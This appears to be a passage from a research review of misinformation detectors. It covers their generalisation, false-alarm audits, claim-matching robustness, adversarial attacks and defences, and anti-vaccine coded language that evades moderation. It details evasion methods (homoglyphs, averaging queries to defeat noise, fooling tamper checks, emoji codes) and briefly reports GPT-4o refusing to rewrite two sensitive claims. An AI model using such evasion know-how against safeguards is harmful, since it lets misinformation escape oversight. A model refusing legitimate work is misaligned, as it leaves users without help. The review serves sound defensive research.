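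In *Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection*, Suprem and Pu (2022) trained a detector on each of nine collections and tested it on all nine. Averaging their results gives an F-score of 0.86 on the collection a detector was trained on and about 0.55 on the other eight. Part of this gap is unavoidable because the collections label different things, and even a perfect judge of truth would disagree with some of the labels.

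Suprem and Pu found that retraining the whole network, rather than only its final layer, raised a detector's average score from 0.78 to 0.86 on texts from the collection it was trained on and from 0.50 to 0.55 on other collections. In some cases, however, it made a detector worse on other collections. The retrained detectors also did better on unseen texts that resembled their training texts, so the team let a detector abstain when a text looked too unfamiliar. For a detector trained on CoAID, abstaining raised the score on one set of articles from 0.79 to 0.94 but slightly lowered it on another. The higher scores cover only the texts the detector classified, so someone else still has to judge the rest.

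Newer methods also lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) searches the internal activity of language models for a pattern that separates false claims from true ones. Patterns derived from one dataset of general claims lost up to 20% of their accuracy on another, although the loss tended to be smaller in larger models. Wan and colleagues built two test sets from question-and-answer pairs, with the aim of leaving the facts as the only clue to the label. Detectors that did well on AntiVax, a vaccine dataset, performed up to 39.8% worse on these sets, only slightly better than guessing.

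### A million comments from before the pandemic

Test sets drawn from other misinformation collections still contain far more misinformation than a real platform does. Most posts on a platform are harmless and have nothing to do with COVID-19, but checking enough of them by hand to measure a false-alarm rate is expensive. *Auditing and Robustifying COVID-19 Misinformation Datasets via Anticontent Sampling* (Yoo and KhudaBukhsh, 2023) avoids this expense by using posts written before the disease existed. None of these posts can contain misinformation about COVID-19, so every one that a COVID-19 detector flags is a false alarm.

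One audit ran four BERT detectors, each trained on a different COVID-19 dataset, on a million YouTube comments. The comments were posted before 12 December 2019 on the channels of CNN, Fox News, MSNBC and One America News Network.

| Training collection | Share of misinformation in it | F-score on its own misinformation | F-score on misinformation in other collections | Old comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
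| Infodemic | 30% | 0.79 | 0.05–0.40 | 1.7% |
| CMU-MisCov19 | 18% | 0.69 | 0.05–0.31 | 7.6% |
| Rumor | 66% | 0.90 | 0.12–0.53 | 18.3% |
| CoAID | 74% | 0.91 | 0.12–0.77 | 62.2% |

The detector with the best score on its own test set flagged 62.2% of the old comments, so choosing among the four by test score would have selected the one least fit for use. The two worst detectors were trained on collections that consist mostly of misinformation, which may have biased them toward flagging unclear texts. CoAID's texts also average only 11 words and come from news media, so the detector trained on them may have learned little about how people write comments.

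Yoo and KhudaBukhsh also labelled 4,987 comments from the pandemic and found misinformation in 83 of them, or 1.7%. When misinformation is this rare, even a moderate false-alarm rate produces far more wrong flags than correct ones. A detector trained on five collections combined flagged 14.3% of the old comments. If it flagged the same share of harmless comments from the pandemic, it would wrongly flag about 141 in every 1,000 comments. Even if it caught all 17 comments containing misinformation, only about one flag in nine would be correct.

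Yoo and KhudaBukhsh also used the old comments to fix the combined detector. They ran it on all one million comments and added the 500 it was most confident were misinformation to the training data, labeled as harmless without manual review. They then retrained the detector and repeated these steps until its score on a validation set stopped improving, which happened after two rounds.

| Comments added to the training data | Old comments flagged | Pandemic comments flagged |
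|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| 1,000 random old comments | 3.7% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 random pandemic comments, all assumed harmless | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| 500 most confident false alarms | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 1,000 most confident false alarms, in two rounds | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement came from including ordinary comments. Even random pandemic comments worked well, although a few presumably contained misinformation. Choosing the worst false alarms helped further. Before the repair, four of the five pandemic comments that the detector flagged with the highest confidence had nothing to do with COVID-19, including one about Ohio State University admitting Chinese students. Afterwards, the top five were all about the virus.

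It is less clear how much misinformation the repaired detector still catches. Its overall F-score rose from 0.88 to 0.95, but 91% of the test texts were harmless, so that score depends mostly on avoiding false alarms. The detector flags 1.4% of pandemic comments, which is close to the true misinformation rate of 1.7%, but the comments it flags may not be the ones that contain misinformation. The added comments and most of the test texts came from the same YouTube channels, so the repair may work less well on another platform.

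The method labels the added comments harmless, but two of the 200 that Yoo and KhudaBukhsh examined spread misinformation about other diseases. One claimed that Bill Gates was using the flu shot for population control. The harmless label is correct for a COVID-19 detector, but training on these comments could teach it to accept similar claims about COVID-19 vaccines.

### Vaccines and later topics

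Patwa and colleagues released the Constraint 2021 dataset in November 2020, before mass vaccination began in most countries, so it contains nothing about vaccine passes or the Omicron variant. A detector trained on it must classify claims about these topics using what it learned from older ones.

*Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment* (2020) trained classifiers of attitudes to vaccines on data from successive periods and tested them on later data. Performance dropped abruptly in January 2020. BERT was more accurate than a simpler classifier but lost a similar proportion of its performance. The loss was greatest for anti-vaccine messages, either because anti-vaccine arguments change faster than others or because the training data contained too few of them.

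*Examining Temporalities on Stance Detection towards COVID-19 Vaccination* (2023) illustrates how a new topic causes errors. One of its datasets runs from November 2020 to April 2022, but vaccine passes arrived only in May 2021, so a model trained on the earliest tweets would have no examples of people objecting to them. A random split hides this problem because it puts tweets from every period in both the training and test sets. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) confirms that random splits overstate how well comment-moderation classifiers perform on later comments. It also reports a sharp drop in performance at the start of the pandemic, and warns that keeping outdated comments in the training data can make a classifier worse on new ones.

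In calmer periods, a change of source may hurt detectors more than the passage of time. *Yesterday's News* (2024) tested misinformation detectors on several kinds of shift and found new classes of publisher particularly difficult, while year-to-year changes within a publisher had less effect than expected. This fits the Constraint 2021 results, where the detector failed on tweets about the same disease from different writers. A new outbreak would probably cause both problems, since it would bring new vocabulary and new people posting about it.

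### Everyday edits to known claims

Claim matching, which finds an existing fact-check for a new post, has to recognise old claims that return in new wording. It usually relies on an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, and ranks fact-checks by how close their numbers are to the post's. *When Claims Evolve* tested twelve such models on six kinds of edit that social media users make to claims: changes of capitalisation, typos and slang, negation, replaced names, rewrites by a language model, and translation into four varieties of English, including Nigerian Pidgin and Singlish.

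GPT-4o wrote the edits and then, given a second prompt, rejected any that no longer matched the fact-check or didn't sound natural. When people checked its decisions, every edit it had approved was valid, but it had also rejected many valid ones.

Each ranking received a score from 0 to 100. If a claim has one matching fact-check, the score is 100 when the match comes first, 50 when it comes second, and 0 when it isn't in the top 20. The table shows how many points four of the models lost or gained on one of the two datasets. The number after the slash is the change when a larger model, called a reranker, re-sorted the 50 best candidates.

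| Edit | DistilRoBERTa | MPNet | Sentence-T5 large | SFR-Embedding-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | −35.4 / −25.5 | 0.0 / +0.1 | −9.9 / −4.8 | −0.6 / +0.2 |
| Heavy typos and slang | −13.9 / −9.2 | −8.4 / −4.7 | −5.4 / −2.0 | −0.5 / −1.1 |
| One negation | +1.8 / −5.2 | +0.2 / −6.7 | −27.2 / −18.5 | −1.2 / −6.4 |
| All names replaced | −5.4 / −7.4 | −9.8 / −1.3 | −5.4 / −1.5 | −1.1 / +0.9 |
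| Heavy rewrite by a language model | +5.3 / −1.0 | +1.8 / −1.7 | +1.7 / 0.0 | +0.7 / −0.7 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | −6.6 / −6.1 | −8.5 / −6.3 | −3.2 / −4.0 | −1.2 / −0.9 |

Changes in capitalization lower the performance of models whose tokenizers treat "apple" and "Apple" as different tokens, but don't affect MPNet, which ignores case. Sentence-T5 probably does badly on negation because it was trained to give contradictory sentences dissimilar embeddings, even though a claim and its negation need the same fact-check.

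Rewriting text with a language model fools many style-based detectors, but here it did little harm and often helped the first search. SFR-Embedding-Mistral, built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, was the most stable of the four. Still, replacing all the names lowered its score by 9.4 points on the other dataset, which matches tweets with full fact-checking articles.

Reranking reduced many of the losses but couldn't restore a fact-check that the first search had left out of the top 50. It also made negation more harmful for three of the four models, so the reranker itself seems sensitive to negation.

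The researchers then tried to repair MPNet, a small, widely used model whose score had fallen from 76 to 68 when claims contained typos. Fine-tuning it on pairs of claims and fact-checks raised its score to 77 on misspelt claims and 90 on unedited ones, which widened the gap from 8 points to 13. Asking GPT-4o to rewrite each claim in a standard form before the search closed the gap, with scores of 77 on unedited claims and 78 on misspelt ones. Combining the two methods gave 89 on both. These results may overstate the benefit of rewriting, because GPT-4o also wrote the edits and may find its own typos easier to undo than those of real users. GPT-4o also refused to rewrite two claims with sensitive political or religious content, a drawback in a tool for handling misinformation.

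A better test used claims from a different period and platform, supplied by Meedan, a non-profit that supports fact-checkers. On these claims, the combined repair raised MPNet's score from 53 to 62. NV-Embed-v2, another model built on a 7-billion-weight language model, scored 64 without repair, but such models are slower and need more storage.

### Average errors and worst cases

An audit measures a detector's average error on ordinary texts, so a good result doesn't show how badly the detector could do in the worst case, which is what an attacker searches for. BODEGA's BERT fact-checker had an F-score of 0.94 on unaltered texts, but replacing characters with lookalikes (homoglyphs) reversed 97% of its verdicts.

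Attack results can be just as misleading about ordinary use. A targeted attack counts only the flagged misinformation that gets through after it is altered, so a detector that flags nearly everything would look robust. The detector that Bang and colleagues trained on all of Constraint 2021 might do well in such a test, but it flags most true tweets, so it would be useless on a platform. Detecting this problem requires an audit with a realistic share of harmless posts.

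Reducing a detector's false alarms may also affect how much misinformation it misses. Yoo and KhudaBukhsh's repair trains a detector to classify many angry political comments as harmless. This might make it easier to disguise misinformation as such a comment, or harder if the detector now relies more on what is said about the virus. Their tests contain no altered misinformation, so they can't show which happens.

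The same cue can still cause both kinds of failure. If a detector has learned that the style of a health agency means "real", it will flag true tweets by ordinary people as false, as Bang and colleagues observed. It should also accept a false claim written as an official bulletin with case numbers. An audit of existing posts could easily miss this second weakness, because few people write false claims that way unless they are trying to evade a detector.

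## Trials of defences

How good a defence looks depends heavily on how its designers test it. In the easiest test, a replay, the defended detector must correctly classify altered texts that fooled the undefended one. A harder test reruns the attack program to search for new weaknesses in the defended detector. In an adaptive test, the attacker also knows what the defence is and changes method to get round it. A propagandist whose old edits had stopped working would look for new ones, so success in a replay is weak evidence that a defence would last.

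### Adversarial training on altered texts

Adversarial training adds altered texts, with their correct labels, to a detector's training data. InCrediblAE's organisers, Przybyła and colleagues, first fine-tuned RoBERTa on the training texts, then used BERT-ATTACK to generate adversarial examples from the same texts, and finally fine-tuned RoBERTa again on the originals plus the successful examples. To save computing time, they attacked only 6,000 of the 60,235 hyperpartisan articles. The competing teams could query the finished detector, so they reran their attacks against it.

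The table shows how many verdicts four attacks changed, first for plain BERT and then for the adversarially trained RoBERTa.

| Task | BERT-ATTACK | DeepWordBug | OpenFact | TextTrojaners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 96% → 67% | 29% → 21% | 100% → 99% | 100% → 100% |
| Propaganda | 70% → 32% | 36% → 17% | 97% → 93% | 99% → 97% |
| Fact checking | 77% → 79% | 53% → 46% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
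| Rumours | 44% → 41% | 23% → 18% | 78% → 71% | 80% → 87% |
| COVID-19 | 74% → 68% | 39% → 28% | 91% → 99% | 98% → 100% |

BERT-ATTACK, the program used in training, became much less successful on propaganda and hyperpartisan news, but hardly less so on rumours and COVID-19 tweets. The strongest entries still changed nearly every verdict outside the rumour task, and OpenFact, the winner, changed 99% of verdicts on COVID-19 tweets. The defended detector did make some attacks harder. TextTrojaners' program needed about 10,290 queries per propaganda sentence, up from 4,100 against BERT, and its edits damaged the text more, as the semantic score fell from 0.71 to 0.55.

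These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training, because the competition had no RoBERTa without it. DeepWordBug's misspellings also became less effective in every task, although the training examples all came from BERT-ATTACK. Either the training helped against an unfamiliar kind of edit or RoBERTa is harder to fool with misspellings. The organisers don't report the detector's accuracy on unaltered texts, so any loss caused by the defence is unknown.

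Moon and colleagues made the missing comparison by attacking RoBERTa with TextFooler before and after adding altered texts to its training data, though only on film reviews and on news stories sorted by topic. The attack's success rate fell from 99% to 69% on reviews and from 75% to 35% on news topics, and accuracy on unaltered texts didn't fall. Without the altered texts, switching from BERT to RoBERTa changed the success rate by less than 8 points in either direction. The training therefore probably explains more of the large drops on propaganda and hyperpartisan news than the architecture does.

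The lack of improvement in fact checking may come from the added training examples. BERT-ATTACK often changes a fact in these texts, so the correct label may change too. If the added examples kept their original labels, as is usual, some taught the detector to ignore details it should check. Similarly, Chen, Ji and Evans found that training BERT against synonym swaps made it worse at noticing antonyms.

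### A replay with near-perfect results

A more recent trial seems far more successful. In *A Comprehensive Approach to Fake News Detection with Adversarial Training and Model Explainability*, Cristescu and Spînu (2026) trained RoBERTa on about 85,000 news articles from 2015 to 2017, and it reached an F-score of 99.5% on fake articles. They then attacked 800 test articles with each of three programs. TextFooler changed 86% of the verdicts, PWWS changed 81%, and TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with word swaps, changed 68%. The edits were heavy, replacing about 34 words per article.

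Cristescu and Spînu retrained the detector on 11,000 articles, half of them originals and half altered versions that had fooled it. Its F-score on the original data fell by only about half a point, to 99%, and it also scored 99% on a test set that mixed original and altered articles.

However, the altered test articles came from the same three programs as the training examples and were made to fool the original detector. Cristescu and Spînu didn't test the retrained detector on attacks absent from its training or rerun the three programs against it. They leave adaptive attacks to future work.

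The retrained detector could have done well without becoming much more robust. The attack programs replaced "said" more than 700 times, often with "aforesaid" or "stated", so odd synonyms were a clear sign of an attack. Every altered article in the data had also fooled the original RoBERTa, so a detector would get nearly all of them right if it learned to recognise the odd wording and reverse its old verdict. In InCrediblAE, where BERT-ATTACK could search again after the training, it still changed 67% of the verdicts on news articles.

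### Adversarial training on internal representations

Some developers use "adversarial training" for a method that produces no altered texts at all. It makes a small change to the numbers that represent each token, in the direction that most reduces the probability of the correct label:

r = −ε × g / ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient, which measures how the logarithm of that probability varies with each number, and ε sets the size of the change. The network then trains to give the correct label despite the change. The shifted numbers need not correspond to any actual word.

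In *Transformer-based Language Model Fine-tuning Methods for COVID-19 Fake News Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied this method to CT-BERT and the Constraint 2021 posts. The F-score rose from 0.984 to 0.986, or five fewer errors among 2,140 test posts. They describe the result as more robust, but they didn't attack the detector, so their experiment shows only a slight gain in ordinary accuracy.

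Tests of a related method, FreeLB, suggest that the protection is modest and unreliable. Moon and colleagues found that it reduced TextFooler's success rate against RoBERTa from 99% to 81% on film reviews but made no difference on news topics. The gain on reviews came from the best of three training runs, which differed only in their random starting point. RoBERTa's accuracy under attack was 17.3% in that run and 0.2% in the worst one.

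### Training on the most damaging rewrite

SheepDog applies adversarial training to whole articles by adding versions in different styles. *MANTIS* (2026) goes further and chooses the most damaging version of each article. GPT-5-mini first writes six versions of every training article: in the style of a mainstream newspaper or a tabloid, in neutral or emotional language, and framed as public information or as a bid for attention. At each training step, the program finds the version on which the detector, a Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, currently does worst. It then trains the detector on that version and the original together:

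loss = λ × (loss on the original) + (1 − λ) × (loss on the worst version)

The weight λ is about 0.7, so the original counts for more. In a human check of 60 rewrites, including some in Chinese, 58 kept the factual claims.

The next table gives F-scores on unaltered articles and the share of correct verdicts that at least one of three test rewrites overturned.

| Detector | PolitiFact: F-score | PolitiFact: overturned | GossipCop: F-score | GossipCop: overturned |
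|---|---|---|---|---|
| SheepDog | 0.88 | 16.5% | 0.76 | 8.6% |
| AdSent | 0.90 | 8.6% | 0.78 | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.1, trained on originals only | 0.93 | 11.8% | 0.78 | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1, originals and a random rewrite | 0.93 | 9.8% | 0.77 | 9.0% |
| MANTIS | 0.94 | 7.5% | 0.79 | 5.1% |

The third row gives the comparison missing from the AdSent study. Llama 3.1 with no defence was more stable than SheepDog on PolitiFact and than AdSent on GossipCop. Much of the apparent benefit of a defence may therefore come from using a larger model and training it for the task.

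Choosing the worst rewrite seems to help. On GossipCop, adding the worst rewrite nearly halved the share of overturned verdicts, while adding a random one barely reduced it. The PolitiFact result is less informative because the test set has only 90 articles, and AdSent and MANTIS differ by about one article. MANTIS also did not reduce accuracy on unaltered articles.

The test rewrites came from the same model and instructions as the training rewrites, which gives MANTIS an advantage over the other two defences. On the publisher-style attacks designed for the SheepDog study, its F-scores were between 0.82 and 0.89, about the same as AdSent's 0.84 to 0.88. But MANTIS needs much less processor time because it doesn't rewrite incoming articles. On a set of Chinese articles, it used 0.17 hours, compared with 14 for AdSent. Neither had been trained for the task in Chinese, and neither was right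 much more than 60% of the time on these articles.

GPT-5-mini wrote the rewrites without consulting the finished MANTIS detector, so no attacker adapted to it. *RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector against an opponent that does adapt. In each of five rounds, a small language model changes facts in 500 real articles, and the detector trains on the results and 500 other real articles. The detector can compare each article with three passages retrieved from a collection of about 811,000 news stories. After each round, the language model receives a list of the words that made the detector more likely to label an article fake, along with advice on how to revise its fakes.

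These fakes aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, because changing the facts also changes the correct label. The method addresses detectors' failure to detect false facts written in a newspaper's style. Ma and colleagues report that the detector beat other trained detectors with access to retrieved evidence, and that it did better on fakes from an attacker it had not trained against. However, the opponent's adaptation was limited and came mostly from the written feedback, because each round adjusted the language model's weights only once, on a single example.

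### Cleaning up characters and spelling

Character edits are easier to undo than rewrites. A program can convert look-alike characters back to ordinary letters and delete invisible ones before the tokenizer processes the text. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes such a program, which uses a table of look-alikes because standard Unicode conversions leave many of them unchanged.

The program worked better when the detector was trained on raw text and only the texts it received in use were cleaned. Cleaning the training texts as well removed the disguised examples from which the detector could learn to resist such edits. This experiment tested detectors of AI-written text, so the size of the benefit for misinformation detectors is unknown.

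A filter that uses a table to replace homoglyphs with the original characters would probably help. In fact checking, BERT changed its verdict on nearly all of SINAI's homoglyph texts. With a complete table, the filter would restore the original texts, so the detector would give its original verdicts. None of the three detectors in InCrediblAE had such a filter. An attacker who adapted would look for characters missing from the table, but adding a missing character would block its use in every text.

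The cleaning requires negligible computation but can damage legitimate text. The program in *DeBERTa-ConPara* strips accents and converts certain Cyrillic and Greek letters to Latin ones. This does little harm to English posts, but it would garble Russian ones and merge some Spanish words that differ only by an accent. A platform with users in many languages would have to identify each post's language first.

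Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) review earlier defences in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* and conclude that spelling correction works well against character edits and helps with some rare synonyms. It doesn't help against common synonyms or whole rewrites, because these contain no misspellings to correct.

### Combining models and rephrasings

If several detectors vote, an edit has to fool most of them. In tests by Glenski and colleagues, a vote of three models was one of the best defences against random edits to tweets. Chai and colleagues doubt that voting helps against deliberate attacks, but they misreport the results they cite from Jin and colleagues. They write that film reviews altered to fool one network also fooled two others 84.9% and 90.2% of the time, when those are the percentages of altered reviews that the other networks still classified correctly.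 Voting should therefore work quite well against edits designed for a single detector. It offers less protection if the attacker can query the whole group and search for an edit that changes the result of the vote.

The defence that Chai and colleagues propose combines models with rephrasings. Llama first rewrites each incoming text several times without changing its meaning. Five detectors (BERT, RoBERTa and three relatives) then score the original and all the rewrites. In the simplest version, with one detector and N rewrites, the final score is the average:

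final score = (p₀ + p₁ + … + p_N) / (N + 1)

If an edit lowers a rumour's score p₀ to 0.3 but four rewrites each score 0.8, the average of all five scores is 0.7, so the detector still flags the rumour. The full system also learns how much weight to give each score, and gives less to detectors and rewrites whose scores vary widely. The detectors and the weighting both go through adversarial training, on separate sets of texts.

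Chai and colleagues tested the system on 6,425 tweets from PHEME, as well as on hate speech and extremist posts. They used four attacks, including DeepWordBug and TREPAT, and assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works. They report that the system was more accurate under attack than earlier defences. This is one of the few trials to test a defence on social-media rumours against edits to characters, words and whole sentences.

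The method depends on the detectors classifying most of the rewrites correctly. That is plausible if the attacker has changed one influential word, since Llama will probably phrase the sentence differently. It is less plausible if the attacker has changed the style. If the defence's rewrites are more neutral than the original, they could also cause the detectors to miss misinformation that nobody has altered, as neutral rewrites did in the AdSent study. The method would be expensive for a platform with millions of posts, because a language model has to write variants of each text and five detectors have to score every variant.

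### Random noise inside the network

A defender can disrupt an attack program's ranking of important words by making the detector's scores slightly random. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) add fresh random noise to every layer of the network each time it processes a text. The noise is too small to change many classifications of ordinary texts, but it can make an unimportant word look like the most important one.

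On film reviews, this defence reduced TextFooler's success against BERT from 87% to 47% and raised the number of queries from about 440 to 2,760. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by 0.2 points, and running time rose by 2.6%. On news topics, the attack's success fell from 61% to 46%. The defence requires no retraining, so an operator could add it to a detector already in use.

Hoang and colleagues also tried an attack that uses only the detector's verdicts, which are all an outsider on a platform would see. Its success rate fell from 38% to between 6% and 15%, depending on the amount of noise.

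An obvious way round the defence is to submit the same text many times and average the scores. The noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of submissions, so 16 submissions reduce it to a quarter. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the averaged ranking would be close to the original one, but they didn't test this attack. The protection therefore depends partly on whether the operator limits queries.

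An experiment by Moon and colleagues suggests that averaging could have a large effect. They hid two random words of each text from a detector. An attack succeeded 77% of the time when the detector used one such copy, but 96% when it averaged its scores over 50. Averaging made the scores steadier, which evidently helped the attack program more than the detector. Moon and colleagues conclude that the apparent robustness came largely from disrupting the attack.

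### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also uses noise, but bases each prediction on many randomly altered copies of the text. Moon and colleagues add noise inside the network and hide the words that most influence the prediction, since an attacker is likely to have changed those. In their attack tests, they averaged the detector's scores instead of taking a majority vote, because a vote could have hindered the attack programs and made the defence look better than it was.

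The table shows TextFooler's success rate against RoBERTa on film reviews in two studies. Hoang and colleagues let the attack change at most 10% of the words, while Moon and colleagues set no such limit.

| Defence | At most 10% of words changed | No added limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 99% |
| FreeLB | 68% | 81% |
| SAFER (votes over random synonyms) | 32% | 66% |
| Noise in every layer | 32% | not tested |
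| Noise and hidden words | not tested | 21% |

Moon and colleagues' method was the strongest defence in their study, and accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 93%. On news topics, it reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 21% without lowering RoBERTa's accuracy, but BERT's accuracy on unaltered news fell by about one percentage point.

TextFooler succeeded against SAFER about twice as often when it could change more words, so a success rate of 32% depends on the limit on the attacker as well as the strength of the defence. SAFER is also slow, taking 1,772 seconds to classify a set of reviews that plain BERT classified in 75.

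Neither these smoothing results nor the results for noise inside the network come from misinformation data. Film reviews are probably easier to defend, because hiding a few influential words usually leaves other evidence. In a short false claim, the hidden word may be the name or number that makes it false.

### Spotting altered texts

A defender can also leave the detector as it is and add a separate check for tampering. Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2023), in *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks*, trained a model to find camouflaged words, such as those with letters replaced by symbols or split up by punctuation. It works in five languages and had an overall F-score of 0.88. But the team's own software produced the camouflage for both training and testing, so the score doesn't measure how well the model would recognise camouflage that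 users invent.

A platform that blocked every text with signs of altered words would also block many honest posts, because careless typing can leave the same signs. In the MALCOM study of generated comments, a filter for suspicious spellings removed about a third of the real comments.

An attacker can exploit this weakness. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) tests three checks for altered text on four datasets and with four classifiers. The attack edits a text so that the check gives the wrong result while the classifier still labels the text correctly. The accuracy of the three checks fell by 36, 39 and 61 points on average, while the classifiers stayed as accurate as before or improved. The two results then conflict, and a moderator can't easily tell which is wrong. Enough false alarms could lead moderators to ignore the check, even if none of the edits gets a false story past the classifier.

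## Live platforms and the moderation pipeline

On a live platform, a detector is one part of a moderation pipeline that also includes user reports, reviewers, fact-checkers and rules for handling flagged posts. Outsiders cannot measure this pipeline the way BODEGA measures a detector, because they see neither its scores nor all the posts it has evaluated. Most of the evidence comes from observing what people post and what stays online.

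### Coded language about vaccines

In July 2021, Facebook banned the hashtag #VaccinesKill, two years after Instagram did. Salon's *The code words anti-vaxxers use to evade Facebook bans* (2021) cites an NBC News report that anti-vaccine groups were adapting to the crackdown by renaming themselves "Dance Party" or "Dinner Party". Members of these groups wrote "danced" or "drank beer" to mean "got vaccinated", "pizza" for Pfizer and "Moana" for Moderna, according to The Week's *How anti-vaccine groups are camouflaging themselves on Facebook*.

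In *People are using coded language to avoid social media moderation*, Steinberg (2021) found users writing "vaccine" as "vachscene" and "wax seen", spelling "COVID" with a zero, and using a unicorn emoji to mean vaccines. Some also covered parts of words in images, presumably to defeat software that reads text in pictures. Huertas-García and colleagues cite Spanish examples, collected by the research group EU DisinfoLab, in which "vacuna" ("vaccine") was disguised with digits, punctuation or reordered syllables.

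In September 2022, the BBC's *Anti-vax groups use carrot emojis to hide Facebook posts* described groups that used a carrot emoji in place of "vaccine". One had more than 250,000 members and had existed for over a year. Its rules required members to "use code words for everything" and never write "COVID", "vaccine" or "booster".

These disguises resemble the edits in laboratory studies, where an attack program searches for a change that reverses one detector's classification of one text. But the groups agreed on a vocabulary and used it in all their posts, without knowing which words affected the detector's classification or whether a detector had screened them at all.

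Damilola Ayeni, a doctoral student at Swinburne University in Australia, began interviewing anti-vaccine activists in 2019. The Conversation's *How are social media platforms managing vaccine misinformation* summarises her finding that Facebook groups had become "self-moderating": members predicted what automated tools and fact-checkers would look for and changed their posts accordingly. They posted screenshots instead of text, misspelt or left out key words, and used sarcasm that like-minded readers would understand. One activist reported checking other members' posts and deleting those that were obviously untrue. Moderation can therefore change what a group publishes even when the platform removes nothing.

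Moran, Grasso and Koltai (2022), in *Folk Theories of Avoiding Content Moderation*, studied posts and temporary "stories" by vaccine-opposed Instagram users. They treat the coded keywords as "folk theories", the users' own informal ideas about how the platform decides what people see. Carter (2022), in *Why are anti-vaccine influencers on Instagram using the “Let’s Get Vaccinated” stickers?*, describes a tactic that involved no disguise, in which anti-vaccine accounts attached Instagram's own pro-vaccine stickers to their posts. Some users claimed that this helped them avoid moderation. Nobody outside Instagram knows whether a detector used the sticker as a cue, but if one did, the tactic would work like adding a reassuring word to the toy detector's headline.

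### Why nobody can count the successes

The intent to evade is beyond doubt, since the groups wrote it into their rules. Whether the codes worked is much harder to establish.

The main obstacle is that an observer sees only the posts still online. If Facebook had removed 95% of the posts that used a certain code word, a journalist would find the remaining 5% and might conclude that the code was working. Platforms' own totals don't solve this. Facebook told Steinberg that it had removed 20 million pieces of COVID-19 misinformation and labelled more than 190 million, but nobody can calculate the share it caught without knowing how much it missed.

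Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether misspellings help posts avoid moderation. Facebook put a "partly false" label on a post that misspelt Comirnaty, the brand name of Pfizer's vaccine, as "Cominarty". An Instagram user who wrote "vachscenes" said in the caption that the misspelling was a test of whether it would stop the platform's COVID-19 information sticker from appearing. Eight days later, the post had no sticker. However, this was a single post with no correctly spelt version for comparison, and it made no claim that a fact-checker could have rated.

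The carrot groups are better evidence because their posts did violate Meta's misinformation rules and had escaped enforcement. Meta removed the groups for breaking those rules after the BBC alerted it, but groups of the same kind later reappeared in the BBC's searches. The emoji may not be the reason the posts escaped enforcement, though. Members who agree with one another seldom report one another's posts, and a platform may simply fail to act.

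Plainly worded posts also stay online. *Meta, Misinformation and Children's Health* (H G, 2026) describes a Guardian investigation of Crunchy Moms, a Facebook group with nearly half a million members. According to a summary that Sommer (2026) reposted, the group regularly spread claims that vaccines cause autism and that measles is harmless. The Guardian reported more than 50 rule-breaking posts to Facebook, got no response, and found that nearly all of them stayed online. If plainly worded posts stay online even after they are reported, a coded post that stays online is weak evidence that the code helped.

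A fair test would publish the same claims in plain and coded wording and compare how many the platform removed. An outsider could do this only by spreading misinformation, but a platform could run both versions through its detector without publishing either. Huertas-García and colleagues came closest to such a comparison by searching TikTok for several blocked terms. The terms returned no results or a link to a help service, while respelt versions returned videos. This shows a gap in a list of blocked search words, a much simpler system than a trained detector.

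Large observational studies have the same limitation. In *YouTube COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter*, Axelrod, Harper and Paolillo (2022) collected 339,763 tweets from 2021 that linked to YouTube videos and came from people who had also shared a video that was no longer available. Among the 5,201 most-shared videos, 2,234 contained negative messages about vaccination and 1,806 contained positive ones. The researchers infer that moderation worked poorly for YouTube videos shared on Twitter. However, a negative message isn't necessarily false, and they chose the sample for its links to suspicious videos and could not examine the deleted ones.

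*Explaining Twitter's inability to reduce vaccine misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) reports that, after Twitter began removing content and accounts, vaccine-sceptical accounts produced a larger share of tweets about vaccines and their tweets spread more widely. Evasion could have contributed, but so could growing public opposition to vaccine mandates or declining interest among other users.

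Rachel Moran, one of the researchers behind the Instagram study, told Steinberg that coded language builds a sense of community among those who understand it but may limit how far a post spreads. The 2026 Stanford study of algospeak found a similar trade-off using language models in place of human readers.

### Platform rules in late 2026

Meta's *Misinformation* policy, in the version online in August 2026, still lists false vaccine claims that the company removes, including that vaccines cause autism or sudden infant death, that they are poisonous, and that natural immunity is safer. It also bans promoting dangerous "miracle cures" such as bleach, and allows further removals during public health emergencies. Meta's special COVID-19 rules no longer apply worldwide because the company withdrew them after the global emergency ended, according to a statement reproduced by TechYes.

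Meta's policy bans only some false health claims. It covers a claim about vaccines only if health authorities consider the claim both false and likely to contribute directly to people refusing a vaccine. The labels in most research datasets don't match this rule, so even a perfect detector trained on "true" and "false" posts would not be applying it.

Meta removes the claim that a vaccine doesn't prevent the disease it is meant to prevent, unless the vaccine is for COVID-19, flu or malaria. A post saying that the polio vaccine does nothing to stop people getting the disease therefore breaks the rule, but the same sentence about the flu vaccine doesn't. A detector can't apply this rule if its output stays the same when one name replaces another, as the output of Flores and Hao's detectors mostly did.

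Meta's *Community Standards* allow the company to remove ambiguous or implicit language when the context makes the violation reasonably clear. A post that uses a carrot emoji to mean "vaccine" can therefore break the rules, but the detector or reviewer needs to see the context to recognise the violation.

For misinformation outside its removal categories, Meta uses fact-checkers in many countries and Community Notes, which are short corrections that users write and rate, in the United States. It may also reduce the reach of accounts that repeatedly share misinformation in the removal categories. *Meta’s Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation* (Čejková, 2026) examines a case of AI-made health disinformation in Czechia and describes Meta's broader move from removing content to labelling it.

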